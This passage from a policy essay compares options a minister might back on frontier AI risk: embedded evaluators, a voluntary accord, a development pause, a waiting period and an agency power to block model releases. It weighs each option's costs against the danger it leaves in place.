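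The first two come closest to suiting both camps. A skeptic can see embedded evaluators as a way to show that the alarm is unfounded, while a concerned adviser can expect them to show that it is justified. Outsiders with an employee's access could leak secrets, but the minister could end the arrangement within weeks.

If the concerned adviser is right, the voluntary accord leaves almost all of the danger in place, so she should not treat it as a middle course just because it requires little sacrifice. Lifland's pause is the opposite bet. It keeps the option of building superintelligence later, but lost progress would harm patients and workers from the first day, and a country that had paused might not be able to regain its position.

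The waiting period falls between these two, and its drawbacks would be much smaller if China adopted it too. A minister outside the United States, whose country may have no frontier company to restrain, mostly has to decide which of these agreements to support and whether to demand evaluations before a foreign model goes on sale.

The power to block a model is harder to classify. It does little harm until the agency uses it, but each time the agency would have to decide how much risk is unacceptable, which raises the original question again. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak, and supports the power anyway because the alternative is to let companies judge their own risks. Parliament could at least require the agency to publish which estimate of the risk it used, what losses it expected from the delay, and what result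 would make it lift the block.
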